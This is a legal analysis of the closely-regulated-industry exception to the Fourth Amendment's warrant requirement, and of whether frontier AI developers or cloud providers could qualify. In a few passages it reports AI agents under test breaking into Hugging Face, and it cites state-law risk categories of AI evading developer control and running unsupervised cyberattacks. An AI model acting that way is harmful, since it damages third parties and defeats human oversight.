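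Close regulation was not enough by itself. The Court held that a warrantless inspection of such a business is reasonable only if the law meets three conditions, which courts call the Burger criteria:

1. There must be a "substantial" government interest behind the regulatory scheme under which officials inspect.
2. Warrantless inspections must be "necessary to further [the] regulatory scheme."
3. The inspection program must be "a constitutionally adequate substitute for a warrant" in the certainty and regularity of its application.

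The Court explained that, to satisfy the third condition, a statute must do the two basic jobs of a warrant. It must give the owner notice that the search is lawful and has a defined scope, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion. Quoting *Biswell*, the Court said that to limit discretion, the inspection must be "carefully limited in time, place, and scope."

The Court upheld New York's law allowing warrantless inspections of junkyards. Car owners in the state had reported more than 130,000 thefts in 1976, with losses above $225 million, and junkyards were the main market for stolen vehicles and parts. Stolen parts often moved through a yard quickly, so the Court thought inspectors needed to arrive unannounced. The law limited inspections to business hours and to the relevant records, vehicles and parts.

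The Court was more lenient about the third condition than it had been in *Dewey*. It said the statute gave operators notice to expect regular inspections, but it identified no fixed number of visits like the one for mines. The police unit made five to ten inspections a day, apparently from a list compiled by detectives, and the record did not show why the officers had picked Burger's yard that day.

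Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Burger*, accepted the general rule but saw only "the barest of administrative schemes" in New York. He wrote that Burger's business was not closely regulated "unless most New York City businesses are." In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's own courts relied on the state constitution to reject the exception that the U.S. Supreme Court had applied in *Burger*. A state regulator may therefore need a warrant even where a federal regulator does not.

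### Los Angeles hotels

Nearly three decades later, the Court returned to the subject in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name and address, the size of the party, any parked vehicle, the dates of the stay, the room, the rate and the method of payment. Hotels had to keep these records near the reception desk for 90 days and show them to any city police officer who asked. An operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel operators and a lodging association sued in 2003, challenging the inspection rule itself rather than any particular search.

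The Court ruled against the city by five votes to four. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Anthony Kennedy, Ruth Bader Ginsburg, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan. The majority ruled as it did mainly because the ordinance gave hotel operators no precompliance review, which is a chance to have a neutral decision maker review a demand for records before they face a penalty for refusing it. The city had argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry, so the ordinance only had to meet the more relaxed *Burger* test.

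Sotomayor wrote that over 45 years the Court had identified only four such industries: selling liquor, dealing in guns, mining and running a junkyard. She said that listing them was enough to refute the city's argument. By contrast, nothing inherent in running a hotel "poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare." Hotels were not "intrinsically dangerous" just because criminals could misuse them, since criminals could misuse practically any business premises.

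The city also pointed out that hotels had to hold a license, collect a tax, post their rates and meet sanitary standards. Sotomayor answered that every business in Los Angeles needs a license. Some of the other rules, such as a state requirement to change the linen between guests, applied to fewer businesses, but she concluded that they did not form a comprehensive scheme that would lead an owner to expect periodic inspections. She compared them to the federal labor rules that had not been enough in *Barlow's*, and reasoned that if the hotel rules were enough, it would be hard to imagine a business that did not qualify.

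The city's historical argument also failed. Governments had long treated inns as public accommodations, and a Massachusetts law of 1786 required innkeepers to provide food, lodging and stabling. But Sotomayor wrote that a duty to lodge travelers is different from a duty to admit officials without a warrant.

The Court added that the ordinance would have failed even if hotels had been closely regulated. The city feared that operators would falsify their registers if they had time to object. Sotomayor noted that officials could say this about any recordkeeping rule, and that the police could get a warrant without notifying the hotel or guard the register until a hearing. The ordinance also set no standard for which hotels officers could search or how often. These failures alone were enough to defeat the city's argument, so it is harder to tell how much weight the Court meant to place on danger.

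### Scalia's dissent

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas, thought hotels easily qualified. In his reading, courts in earlier cases had considered how long the government had regulated an industry, how comprehensive the rules were, and whether other places had similar ones. These factors helped show how much privacy an owner could reasonably expect. He did not count the risk of harm among them, and pointed out that automobile junkyards and catering companies that serve alcohol are far from intrinsically dangerous.

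Scalia's criteria strongly supported treating hotels as closely regulated. A 1788 Massachusetts code let officials search public houses without a warrant every Sabbath. Modern rules even covered the washing of drinking glasses, and he considered them much more comprehensive than the junkyard rules in *Burger*. Cities and counties in at least 41 states had register inspection laws like the one in Los Angeles.

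Scalia also dismissed the majority's count of four industries. The Court chooses which cases to hear, so the count reflected those choices more than the number of industries that qualified. Since *Colonnade*, the Court had found only one kind of business not to be closely regulated, which was workplaces in general, in *Barlow's*. Lower courts, which cannot choose their cases, had applied the label to pharmacies, massage parlors, commercial fishing, day care, nursing homes, jewelers, barbershops and rabbit dealers.

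On the *Burger* criteria, Scalia accused the majority of quietly adding a requirement that the government use the least restrictive means available. He argued that officials could also have obtained warrants without notice in *Colonnade*, *Biswell*, *Dewey* and *Burger*, so if that possibility made warrantless searches unnecessary, the Court had implicitly overruled all four cases. He also found the Los Angeles ordinance narrower than the laws the Court had upheld, since it let police see only the register and not enter any private part of the hotel. Justice Samuel Alito, in a separate dissent that Thomas joined, expressed doubts about the majority's approach but mainly argued that the ordinance had enough lawful uses to be upheld.

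Scalia had a point about danger, because the liquor and junkyard cases would be hard to explain if "risk to the public welfare" meant only physical danger. In *Burger*, the Court described the federal interest in *Colonnade* as protecting tax revenue from fraud, and it treated junkyards as a risk because they encouraged car theft. The majority's phrase must therefore include serious economic harm and crime. It is then harder to explain why hotels, which smugglers and traffickers do use, fall outside it. Sotomayor answered that junkyards provide the main market for stolen cars, while hotels merely can be put to bad uses. That distinction is workable, but it leaves plenty of room for argument about industries in between.

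### The industries that lower courts have accepted

Scalia's list was not complete. The Institute for Justice has compiled 18 industries and occupations that lower courts have treated as closely regulated:

- barbershops, day cares, funeral homes, nursing homes and medical providers
- banks, insurance companies and securities agents
- recycling centers, precious metal dealers, commercial trucking and commercial fishing
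- dog breeders, taxidermists, seed producers and sellers of rabbits for research
- convenience stores and cigarette sellers

The institute has a stake in the matter because it litigates against the exception. One of its clients is an Ohio taxidermist who says officials threatened him with jail after he asked a wildlife officer for a warrant. But the institute cites the cases behind its list, which overlaps with Scalia's and with one the Ninth Circuit compiled while ruling for the government.

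The list is less useful as a guide to current law. All but two of the 18 decisions came before *Patel*. Many are from state courts or federal trial courts, whose rulings do not bind judges elsewhere. The institute notes decisions that went the other way, including a Ninth Circuit ruling that medical facilities providing abortions were not closely regulated. Even in the day care decision on the list, the court warned that a business does not fall within the exception merely because it needs a license.

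The list shows that courts have not limited the exception to hazardous work, since it includes barbershops and taxidermists' studios, which are less dangerous than coal mines. If *Patel* made danger a requirement, several of these rulings would be open to challenge.

### Is danger now a requirement?

Hartz, writing for the Tenth Circuit, acknowledges that *Patel* brought some change. Wayne LaFave's leading treatise on search law describes a "previous common assumption" that an industry's status depended on what its members could reasonably expect, not on the harm it might do. Since *Patel* was decided in 2015, the federal appeals courts have had to decide whether an industry must pose a clear and significant risk to qualify as closely regulated, or whether risk is one factor alongside the extent and history of its regulation. The rulings that Hartz and the Ninth Circuit discuss compare as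 follows.

| Court and year | Business | Role of danger | Closely regulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh Circuit, 2016 | Commercial trucking | One factor | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit, 2018 | Precious metal dealers | One factor | Yes |
| Eighth Circuit, 2019 | A rancher's dump truck | Apparently a requirement | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit, 2021 | California massage businesses | Not treated as a requirement | Yes |
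| Fifth Circuit, 2023 | Charter fishing boats | One factor | No |
| Tenth Circuit, 2024 | Boarding and training kennels | One factor | Not shown at that stage |

Courts disagree about whether the exception requires danger, but the split is shallow. The Eighth Circuit's position rests on the wording of *Calzone v. Olson* (2019), which described the exception as applying to closely regulated industries whose operation poses a clear and significant risk. Hartz says only that the court "seems" to view danger as a requirement. The government still won *Calzone*, since overweight or unsafe trucks threaten other drivers and damage roads. Courts that treat danger as one factor have ruled both for and against the government. The choice between the two readings would matter most for a heavily regulated industry that poses no obvious hazard, such as banking or insurance.

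The Fifth Circuit had already treated danger as one of several considerations in *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), a case about medicine. Hartz draws on that decision to list four factors: the history of warrantless inspections in the industry, how extensive and intrusive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions regulate similarly, and whether the industry would threaten public welfare if unregulated. None is decisive. Hartz adds that danger can help the government's case as well as hurt it, because people who take up dangerous work are more likely to expect intrusive inspections.

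This approach fits the older cases better than a strict requirement does. In *Dewey*, the Court said that the pervasiveness and regularity of regulation ultimately mattered, and the *Patel* majority did not claim to overrule *Dewey*. The *Patel* majority also wrote more about the ordinary character of hotel regulation than about danger. Still, a regulated company could fairly argue that the Court has never allowed warrantless inspection of an industry it considered harmless.

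### Massage businesses and precious metals

The Ninth Circuit gave *Patel* the narrowest reading in *Phillip Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), which Judge Owens wrote for a three-judge panel. The case concerned a massage business near Los Angeles. In 2017, the city granted Phillip Killgore a permit with 16 conditions, including that he allow two inspections a year. The next month, an undercover officer reported a proposition for sex, and police searched the business with a warrant. Killgore alleged that in February 2018 city officials entered three more times without consent or a court order and searched areas closed to the public. The city later revoked the permit.

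Owens held that California's massage industry was closely regulated. A state court had found the industry pervasively regulated as early as 1985. State law set certification requirements and governed what massage workers could wear and which parts of the body they could touch. A city ordinance covered lighting, ventilation, windows and locks, and Killgore's permit added rules on opening hours, hygiene and advertising. These rules were far more specific than the duties to hold a license and pay taxes discussed in *Patel*, so the ruling is reasonably consistent with that part of the decision.

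Owens's reason for distinguishing *Patel* is less convincing. He wrote that hotels are a very different business because the Supreme Court has repeatedly protected the privacy of hotel rooms. But those cases protect guests in their rooms, while *Patel* concerned the operator's interest in a register at the front desk. In *Patel*, Sotomayor relied on the absence of inherent risk and on the general nature of hotel regulation. Owens did not ask whether massage poses an inherent risk. He discussed prostitution and human trafficking only under the first *Burger* criterion, as a substantial government interest, and Los Angeles had raised much the same concerns about hotels.

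The court was also generous to the city on the other two criteria. It accepted that inspectors needed surprise because violations could be easy to hide, and did not ask for evidence that warrants had failed. It read the permit's two annual inspections as a minimum, so officials could come more often if they needed to. Scalia would have approved of that reading, but it is hard to reconcile with the *Patel* majority's worry about officers who return as often as they like.

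In *Liberty Coins, LLC v. Goodman* (2018), the Sixth Circuit also refused to read *Patel* as closing the list to new industries, and it held at the first step of the test that precious metal dealers were closely regulated. But the dealers won on part of the inspection law at the second step. According to Hartz, the state had claimed the power to inspect "all books, forms, and records" without a warrant. Its own chief examiner testified that only one dealer in three years had refused a request to see records. The court concluded that warrantless inspections of all those records were unnecessary.

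### The Kansas kennels

*Johnson v. Smith* tested the government's claims further than any of these cases did. Scott Johnson trains bird dogs at the Kansas homestead he shares with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. The Kansas Pet Animal Act required him to have a license, and the state treated accepting it as consent to routine inspections. Since 2018, the act had forbidden inspectors to give notice. If nobody made the premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival, the state charged a $200 fee. The couple sued in 2022, and a federal trial court dismissed the case.

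In June 2024, the Tenth Circuit revived their Fourth Amendment claims. The outcome depended largely on how the court defined the industry. Kansas wanted to group all businesses that house pets, including breeders and pet shops, which governments more commonly inspect. Hartz considered only boarding and training kennels because they differ in a way that matters for inspections. Their customers own the dogs and will go elsewhere if a kennel mistreats them. The Fifth Circuit had made a similar distinction in 2023, when it refused to treat charter fishing boats as part of the commercial fishing industry. A company can therefore sometimes avoid the exception by showing that its part of an industry is different in a relevant way. Dewey's quarry company failed because it could show only that Congress had begun to regulate quarries more recently than other mines.

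Hartz then applied the four factors. Kansas had inspected these kennels without warrants for 33 years, but this carried little weight compared with the history of liquor or junk shops. The state's detailed rules on housing, cleaning, feeding and veterinary care favored its side. But only nine states allowed unannounced, warrantless, routine inspections of such kennels, compared with the 38 that had similar junkyard laws in *Burger*. The court also had to accept, at that stage, the complaint's allegation that training dogs is not inherently dangerous.

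Hartz also said that a court deciding whether an industry is closely regulated should not consider how intrusive the challenged inspection power is, because the power would then justify itself. The Third Circuit had expressed similar doubts in 2016, in a case about producers of sexually explicit material. Hartz's limit only partly answers Stewart's worry about circularity, because a legislature can still pass other detailed rules and rely on those.

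The case later returned to Kathryn Vratil, the trial judge who had originally dismissed it. She held a bench trial on May 27, 2025, and on June 11 she ruled for the couple and struck down the inspections (*Johnson v. Smith*, 2025, reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center). She found that boarding and training kennels were not closely regulated. Kansas argued that they were a new industry because the number of licensed kennels had grown from 189 in March 2022 to 214 in September 2024. Vratil replied that the relevant date was 1991, when Kansas began to regulate boarding kennels, and that nothing showed the industry was new then.

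The state conceded that running a kennel is not inherently dangerous but argued that unregulated kennels could spread disease and neglect animals. The evidence for this was weak, since inspectors did not test for disease or treat it, and a veterinarian already had to inspect each kennel every year. When the legislature was considering the rules, the state attorney general's office and the livestock commissioner both opposed regulating boarding kennels because they saw no demonstrated need.

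Vratil also applied the *Burger* criteria in case kennels were closely regulated after all. Kansas met the third because its rules required an inspection every 15 to 24 months for kennels that had passed their last three, and every 3 to 12 months for those with a recent failure, normally on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The state failed the other two because it had not shown that kennels contributed much to the problems it wanted to solve, or that it needed to inspect them without a warrant. An operator could not cure a sick dog or repair a rotten post in half an hour. Kansas had been able to seek inspection warrants since 2012 but had never used one for a routine inspection, even though officials in the state could sometimes get a search warrant in 15 minutes or less.

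The state replied that it had sought no warrants because nobody refused inspections, and that this showed the system worked. The argument has some force, because operators who face penalties for refusing will rarely refuse, and their cooperation does not show what they would do if they were free to say no. But Hartz had required the government to prove, with evidence from practice, that officials could enforce the rules only through surprise inspections without a warrant, and Kansas had no such evidence.

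Vratil permanently barred Kansas from conducting surprise, routine, warrantless inspections of boarding and training kennels and from penalizing operators who refuse them. The state may still inspect with a warrant or genuine consent, before it first issues a license, and in response to complaints. The order does not affect breeders, pet shops or other businesses covered by the act.

Courts also differ on how much proof the second *Burger* criterion demands. In *Dewey*, the Supreme Court deferred to Congress's judgment that mine inspectors needed to arrive unannounced, and in *Killgore* the Ninth Circuit accepted that violations might be easy to hide. The Sixth and Tenth Circuits looked for evidence that inspectors could not do their work if they needed warrants. The difference over proof may decide more cases than the dispute over danger, because a government that has never tried inspecting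 an industry with warrants will find it hard to prove that warrants do not work.

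## Could frontier AI or cloud computing count as a closely regulated industry?

Questions about proof arise only after the government shows that a business is in a closely regulated industry. Frontier AI developers would probably not qualify under today's laws, but they might if Congress set detailed rules for how they work. Cloud providers that serve the general public have a much stronger argument that the exception doesn't cover them. These conclusions are inferences from rulings about other industries, since none of the decisions described so far involved either kind of company.

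Hartz's four factors are a convenient checklist: danger, the extent of regulation, the history of inspection, and similar laws elsewhere. In the older cases, courts also considered whether people entering the business know they will be inspected.

### Is frontier AI inherently dangerous?

California's legislature has supplied some official evidence of risk. In September 2025 the state enacted SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the country's first frontier AI safety law. The act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), express concern that advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks through both misuse and malfunction. They mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

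A catastrophic risk, under the act, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
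- carried out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

New York and Illinois later adopted almost the same definition.

These findings are weaker than the ones behind the mine safety law. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), Justice Marshall's opinion for the Supreme Court cited mining's "notorious history of serious accidents." California's legislature wrote only that AI systems could have dangerous capabilities if developers were careless.

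In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August. The episode would help the government's case because the break-in resulted from the developer's own testing, with no malicious customer involved, and because SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the dangers it addresses. But nobody has reported damage anywhere near SB 53's thresholds.

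Developers' own documents could also be used as evidence of the industry's risks. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A company that publishes thresholds for catastrophic capabilities would find it awkward to argue in court that its business poses no inherent risk, although it could cite any assessment that found the risk low.

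Developers would reply that people mostly use AI for harmless work and that the worst harms have not happened. SB 53's findings partly support this argument, since they also mention advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. And the *Patel* majority refused to call hotels dangerous merely because criminals can misuse them.

However, the exception has never depended on how many customers do harm. Gun dealing qualifies even though most people who buy guns commit no crimes with them. Hotels don't qualify, and one plausible reason is that a gun adds far more than a room does to a criminal's ability to hurt people. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be closer to a gun than to a hotel room. Losing control of an AI system is more like explosive gas in a mine, a hazard of the work itself that has no counterpart in the hotel business.

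The Court has also deferred to Congress about whether an industry is dangerous. Congress made no explicit finding about stone quarries when it passed the mine act, but the Court presumed that including them amounted to a finding that quarrying was inherently dangerous, because the act dealt only with dangerous industrial work. The Court might defer similarly to an act of Congress confined to the most capable AI models. A city or state could be less sure of deference, since the *Patel* majority made its own judgment about hotels.

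The danger factor probably favors the government for the most capable models, but not for AI in general. A judge might also want a casualty record like mining's, which AI does not have.

### What the state laws require

Three states now regulate frontier developers. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations, and they place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates.

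Those large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and release a transparency report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks of using their models internally, every three months or on another agreed schedule.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act |
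|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year, with a fee |
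| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |

These laws give officials a good deal of information but no right of entry. Under SB 53, officials receive and review reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists rulemaking, information sharing and fines for missing or false disclosure statements among the powers of New York's new office, but it lists no power to inspect. The office may add reporting and publication requirements by regulation.

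Of the three states, Illinois comes closest to government inspection. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call its audit requirement a significant step beyond the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the auditor is a private firm that the developer hires and pays. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note taking. The state then receives a redacted report.

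### Do duties to publish and report amount to close regulation?

The laws mostly govern what developers disclose. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets its risk thresholds, secures unreleased model weights and decides whether to deploy a model. But the company chooses the thresholds and security measures. The act sets no maximum level of risk and requires no particular test.

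Mines and gun shops are regulated differently. Their inspectors compare what is on the premises with rules the government wrote. A mine operator must meet published federal standards, and the mine act requires the government to notify operators of every standard it proposes. A gun dealer must keep the records that federal law specifies.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, defends the states' approach on the ground that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The approach may be good policy, but it leaves the government with less to cite when arguing that the industry is closely regulated.

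The government can answer that a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. In New York, a developer that doesn't comply faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A framework might restrict access to the model weights to certain staff, or commit the company to running certain tests before release, and an inspector could check both. So the laws do create enforceable operating rules, even though each company writes its own.

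A court would probably find this insufficient. Under *Dewey*, the regulatory presence must be so "comprehensive and defined" that owners cannot help knowing that inspectors will come periodically, for specific purposes. The rules hardly meet that description, because they differ from one company to the next, and SB 53 lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

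The confidentiality provisions also help developers. SB 53 lets them redact published documents to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity, and it directs the state to limit which of its staff can see reports on internal use. Illinois allows redactions even in the audit report it receives. The legislatures that wrote these provisions evidently expected developers to keep secrets from the state, which makes it harder to argue that developers have no reasonable expectation of privacy.

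Data centers must also follow rules on matters such as fire safety, wiring and generator exhaust, but these probably add little to the case that the industry is closely regulated. In its brief supporting the hotel operators in *Patel*, Google argued that health rules for hotels had no direct relationship to guest records and so did not reduce the operators' privacy in them. The Court did not explicitly adopt that argument, but it fits the majority's dismissal of the rule about changing bed linen. Similarly, an air quality permit has no bearing on whether officials may read training logs.

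### History, similar laws and what entrants know

The government's case is weakest on history. Officials have no tradition of inspecting AI developers without warrants, or of inspecting them for safety at all. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

New York could present vehicle dismantling as a branch of the old junk trade, but frontier AI is not a branch of any comparable older trade. The closest precedent may be the export controls on encryption software described in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025). The federal government put cryptographic software on its list of munitions, and the developer of an encryption algorithm called Snuffle went to court over the license he needed. Officials have therefore treated some software as dangerous before, but these controls covered exports, not inspections of programmers'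 offices.

Laws elsewhere give the government slightly more support. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers offer their models in those states and nationwide. Three is far fewer than the 38 states with laws like New York's in *Burger*, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, and the laws of three large states can reach most or all of them. But Hartz counted only the states that allowed warrantless inspections of kennels, not all those that regulated them, and no state appears to allow such inspections for frontier AI.

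Developers can also argue that they never agreed to inspections, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all training frontier models before any state regulated the activity. Stewart made the same point about quarry owners in *Dewey*. He quoted a Ninth Circuit opinion that it would be more accurate to say that regulation had "entered" the operator's business than that the operator had submitted to regulation.

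AI companies may find this argument less useful than quarry owners did. A quarry owner who objected to the new law could only close the quarry, but an AI developer decides every few months whether to train another frontier model under whatever law then applies. From January 2027, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement and a paid fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. This requirement is more distinctive than the general business license in *Patel*, because it applies only to large frontier developers. The proposed FRONTIER Act would create a federal duty to register, which would have a similar effect. But registering only puts a company on notice that the government knows it exists, not that it should expect inspections.

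### Nuclear power and the problem of new industries

A passage near the end of *Dewey* is the best authority for setting aside AI's short history. The quarry company had argued that its industry had been regulated only for a short time. Marshall rejected that argument, writing that if length of regulation were the only test, "absurd results would occur," because new industries could never be subject to warrantless inspection, however carefully Congress designed the program. His example was nuclear power, which he said posed "enormous potential safety and health problems."

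Much of Marshall's reasoning helps the government. He wrote about potential problems, so a new industry could qualify before it has caused a disaster. His reasoning also applies to "new or emerging industries" in general, and frontier AI is plainly one. According to Justia, the passage removes the requirement of a long tradition of supervision but keeps the duration of regulation as one factor among several.

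The passage removes an objection, but it doesn't mean that a new and dangerous industry qualifies automatically. Marshall still relied on regulation that was pervasive and regular, as it was for nuclear power. Mark and Scher note that a reactor developer needs a permit to build and a license to operate, and must install features to prevent accidents. Frontier developers face nothing comparable. A court today might find that nuclear power and frontier AI are both new and potentially catastrophic, but that only nuclear power is closely regulated.

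*Los Angeles v. Patel* makes the passage harder to rely on. The Supreme Court quoted the older description of closely regulated industries as having "such a history of government oversight" that an owner could not reasonably expect privacy, and said that history is relevant. Little wrote in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, published on the day of the ruling, that the Court appeared to be restricting its earlier doctrine on these industries. A developer would cite all this and add that in 45 years the Court had recognized only four industries as closely regulated, none of them new.

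Still, *Patel* does not contradict *Dewey* on this point. The majority cited *Dewey* with approval as a case involving real danger. It also rejected the city's claim to a centuries-old tradition of inspecting hotels, so it did not need to decide how to treat an industry that is dangerous but young. The most natural way to read the two decisions together is that a long history helps the government's case, but serious danger and detailed rules can make up for its absence. Lower courts could reasonably disagree, because neither decision involved an industry as new as frontier AI.

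### Can Congress create the status by passing a law?

Suppose Congress declared frontier AI a closely regulated industry and authorized warrantless inspections in the same act. If that act alone could make the industry closely regulated, Congress would control the constitutional limit that is supposed to restrain it. Justice Stewart objected in *Dewey* that under the majority's logic "the scope of the Fourth Amendment diminishes as the power of governmental regulation increases."

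Justia reads *Barlow's* as barring a legislature from extending regulation to an industry and then authorizing warrantless inspections of it. *Dewey*, three years later, weakened any such rule. Quarries had come under federal regulation only 12 years before the disputed inspection. The Court relied on the mine act's own safety standards and inspection schedule, so the challenged statute supplied much of the regulation used to justify its own warrantless inspections.

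In its brief, Los Angeles had relied on the inspection ordinance itself as evidence that hotels were closely regulated. Google called this "entirely circular," since any law that ordered warrantless inspections would then justify itself. The Court seems to have agreed, remarking that the city "wisely refrains" from arguing that the ordinance alone made hotels closely regulated. Hartz similarly refused to count the inspection power that the kennel owners were challenging as evidence of close regulation.

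These rulings suggest that a court would ignore the inspection clause when deciding whether the industry is closely regulated, but would consider the other rules, even those in the same act. A short federal law that said only that officials may enter AI data centers would therefore fail. A law that also required licenses, minimum security for model weights, specified safety tests and detailed records would give the government evidence of close regulation. Its argument would be stronger if the rules had been in force for some years before inspections began, as New York's junkyard rules had been.

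Mark and Scher sketch what such a law might look like, though they don't specifically endorse prioritizing it. Developers would need government approval to train a model, release its weights or sell access to it. The rules could also borrow from nuclear regulation and require developers to keep some systems off outside networks and guard against anyone copying the weights out. Inspectors could check these measures on site, much as they check ventilation in a mine. Mark and Scher analyze free speech, administrative law and due process, and conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. They also warn that agencies may write rules too slowly to keep up with AI. That is a problem here because rules general enough to cover several generations of models may be too vague to count as close regulation.

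The distinction doesn't fully answer Stewart, since Congress could enact extensive rules mainly to justify inspections. Requiring that an industry pose a real risk to the public is the better safeguard, because legislators then couldn't open barbershops to warrantless searches just by regulating them. But this safeguard is partly circular, since the Court in *Dewey* treated Congress's inclusion of quarries in the mine act as equivalent to a finding that quarrying was dangerous. Stewart objected that limestone quarries, sand and gravel operations and underground coal mines had widely different injury rates. A small AI company covered by a broad federal law would similarly object that its risks differ from those of frontier developers.

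Which government writes the rules may matter too. In the liquor, gun and mine cases, federal inspectors enforced federal rules, and in *Burger*, New York City police officers enforced their own state's rules. A federal inspector probably could not rely on the California, New York and Illinois laws to show that frontier AI is closely regulated. According to Wiley's summary, the Trump administration wants comprehensive federal legislation to replace the patchwork of state laws. If Congress replaced the state laws with lighter federal rules, developers would be less regulated than they are now.

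Under current law, there is perhaps a one in ten chance that a court would treat frontier developers as a closely regulated industry. A federal licensing law of the kind just described, backed by specific findings about danger, might raise that chance to slightly better than even. Both figures are rough judgments, and they cover only whether the exception applies to the industry. The inspection program would still have to meet the *Burger* criteria.

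### Cloud providers and the comparison with hotels

Almost anyone can be a cloud provider's customer, including hospitals, shops, schools, banks and people storing family photos. A few customers may train frontier models, and a few may commit crimes.

Cloud computing looks much like the hotel business. Both rent space to large numbers of strangers, almost always for lawful purposes, and both hold records that reveal a lot about their customers. If hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous," it is hard to see how ordinary data storage could be.

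In 2015, Google told the Supreme Court that internet and telecommunications services are also subject to broad regulation, and that this does not reduce their users' privacy. It argued that if general rules and a risk of criminal misuse were enough to make an industry closely regulated, the government could demand customer records from many kinds of business, including email providers. Google noted that criminals use email, just as some people use hotels for prostitution. It added that problems at some businesses of a certain type do not justify warrantless searches of all of them.

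Google was protecting its own business, but its argument evidently made some impression on the majority. The majority wrote that if general regulations were enough to make an industry closely regulated, it would be hard to imagine a business that did not qualify. It cited two briefs in support, including the pages of Google's brief about email and other online services. The justices plainly had companies like Google in mind when they refused to widen the exception, though they did not rule on cloud computing.

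Existing regulation of these companies also tends to protect privacy. Google pointed to the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which bars providers from giving police certain customer communications and records without a subpoena, court order or warrant. California requires companies to notify people whose personal information leaks. By early 2015, the Federal Trade Commission had brought more than 50 cases against companies accused of putting such information at risk. An owner who knows these rules would expect officials to present legal papers before inspecting the premises.

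The state AI laws don't change this much. They regulate whoever trains a frontier model, so a company that only rents out the machines has no duties under them. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run clouds, but they would have those duties as developers to the extent that they also train frontier models. A court would have to consider the two roles separately. Google's brief would help it less as a developer, because it described the industries in the earlier cases as either permeated with crime or selling inherently dangerous products. The government would argue that frontier models are inherently dangerous too.

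The chance that a court would find general cloud services closely regulated is probably below one in twenty. It would stay low even if Congress imposed new reporting duties, because the *Patel* majority was so worried about an exception that could cover any business. The chance is similarly low for landlords of shared data centers, since renting space to all kinds of tenants poses no catastrophic risk in itself.

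A court could treat a provider that builds a campus mainly to train one developer's frontier models differently from an ordinary cloud host. Hartz separated boarding kennels from breeders because the difference was relevant to inspection, and the same method could separate large-scale AI training from ordinary hosting. The danger at such a campus would be nearly the same as at the developer's own site. But the provider could object that it doesn't design, test or release the models, and that no current law regulates this kind of service as a distinct business. If Congress passed a licensing law that explicitly covered the service, the chance that it would count as closely regulated might be about one in three.

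### Where to draw the line around the industry

Much would therefore depend on how a statute defined the industry. The obvious criteria are the computing power used to train a model, a building's electrical capacity, and the developer's size.

A threshold in megawatts would be the easiest to check from outside, and an owner knows the figure before construction starts. But power capacity has little to do with danger. A large building of ordinary web servers could exceed the threshold, while a developer could split a dangerous training run among several smaller sites. A law that defined the industry by megawatts would also cover general cloud services, which would invite the comparison with hotels.

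Revenue has a similar weakness. Having $500 million in sales does not make a company more dangerous, and a test based on revenue alone would cover thousands of businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Revenue is still useful as an additional condition, because it spares small firms and leaves companies that can afford to follow detailed rules.

Training compute is the most closely related to the risk, but it is an imperfect measure. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the act's definitions every year, and to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it. Both questions also matter under the Fourth Amendment, because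 an owner who can't tell whether the law applies can hardly expect an inspection.

The state laws' definition of a large frontier developer, which combines compute with revenue, is therefore the best available starting point. It covers few companies, all doing similar work, and is plausibly linked to the danger that would justify inspecting them. Its main gap is that it describes companies rather than places. Read literally, an inspection law that used it might cover a developer's sales office, or miss the rented hall where the training happens. Congress could fix this by limiting inspections to premises where someone trains a covered model or stores its weights. Officials could still use electrical capacity to help decide which sites to ask about, as long as capacity alone did not expose a building to a warrantless search.

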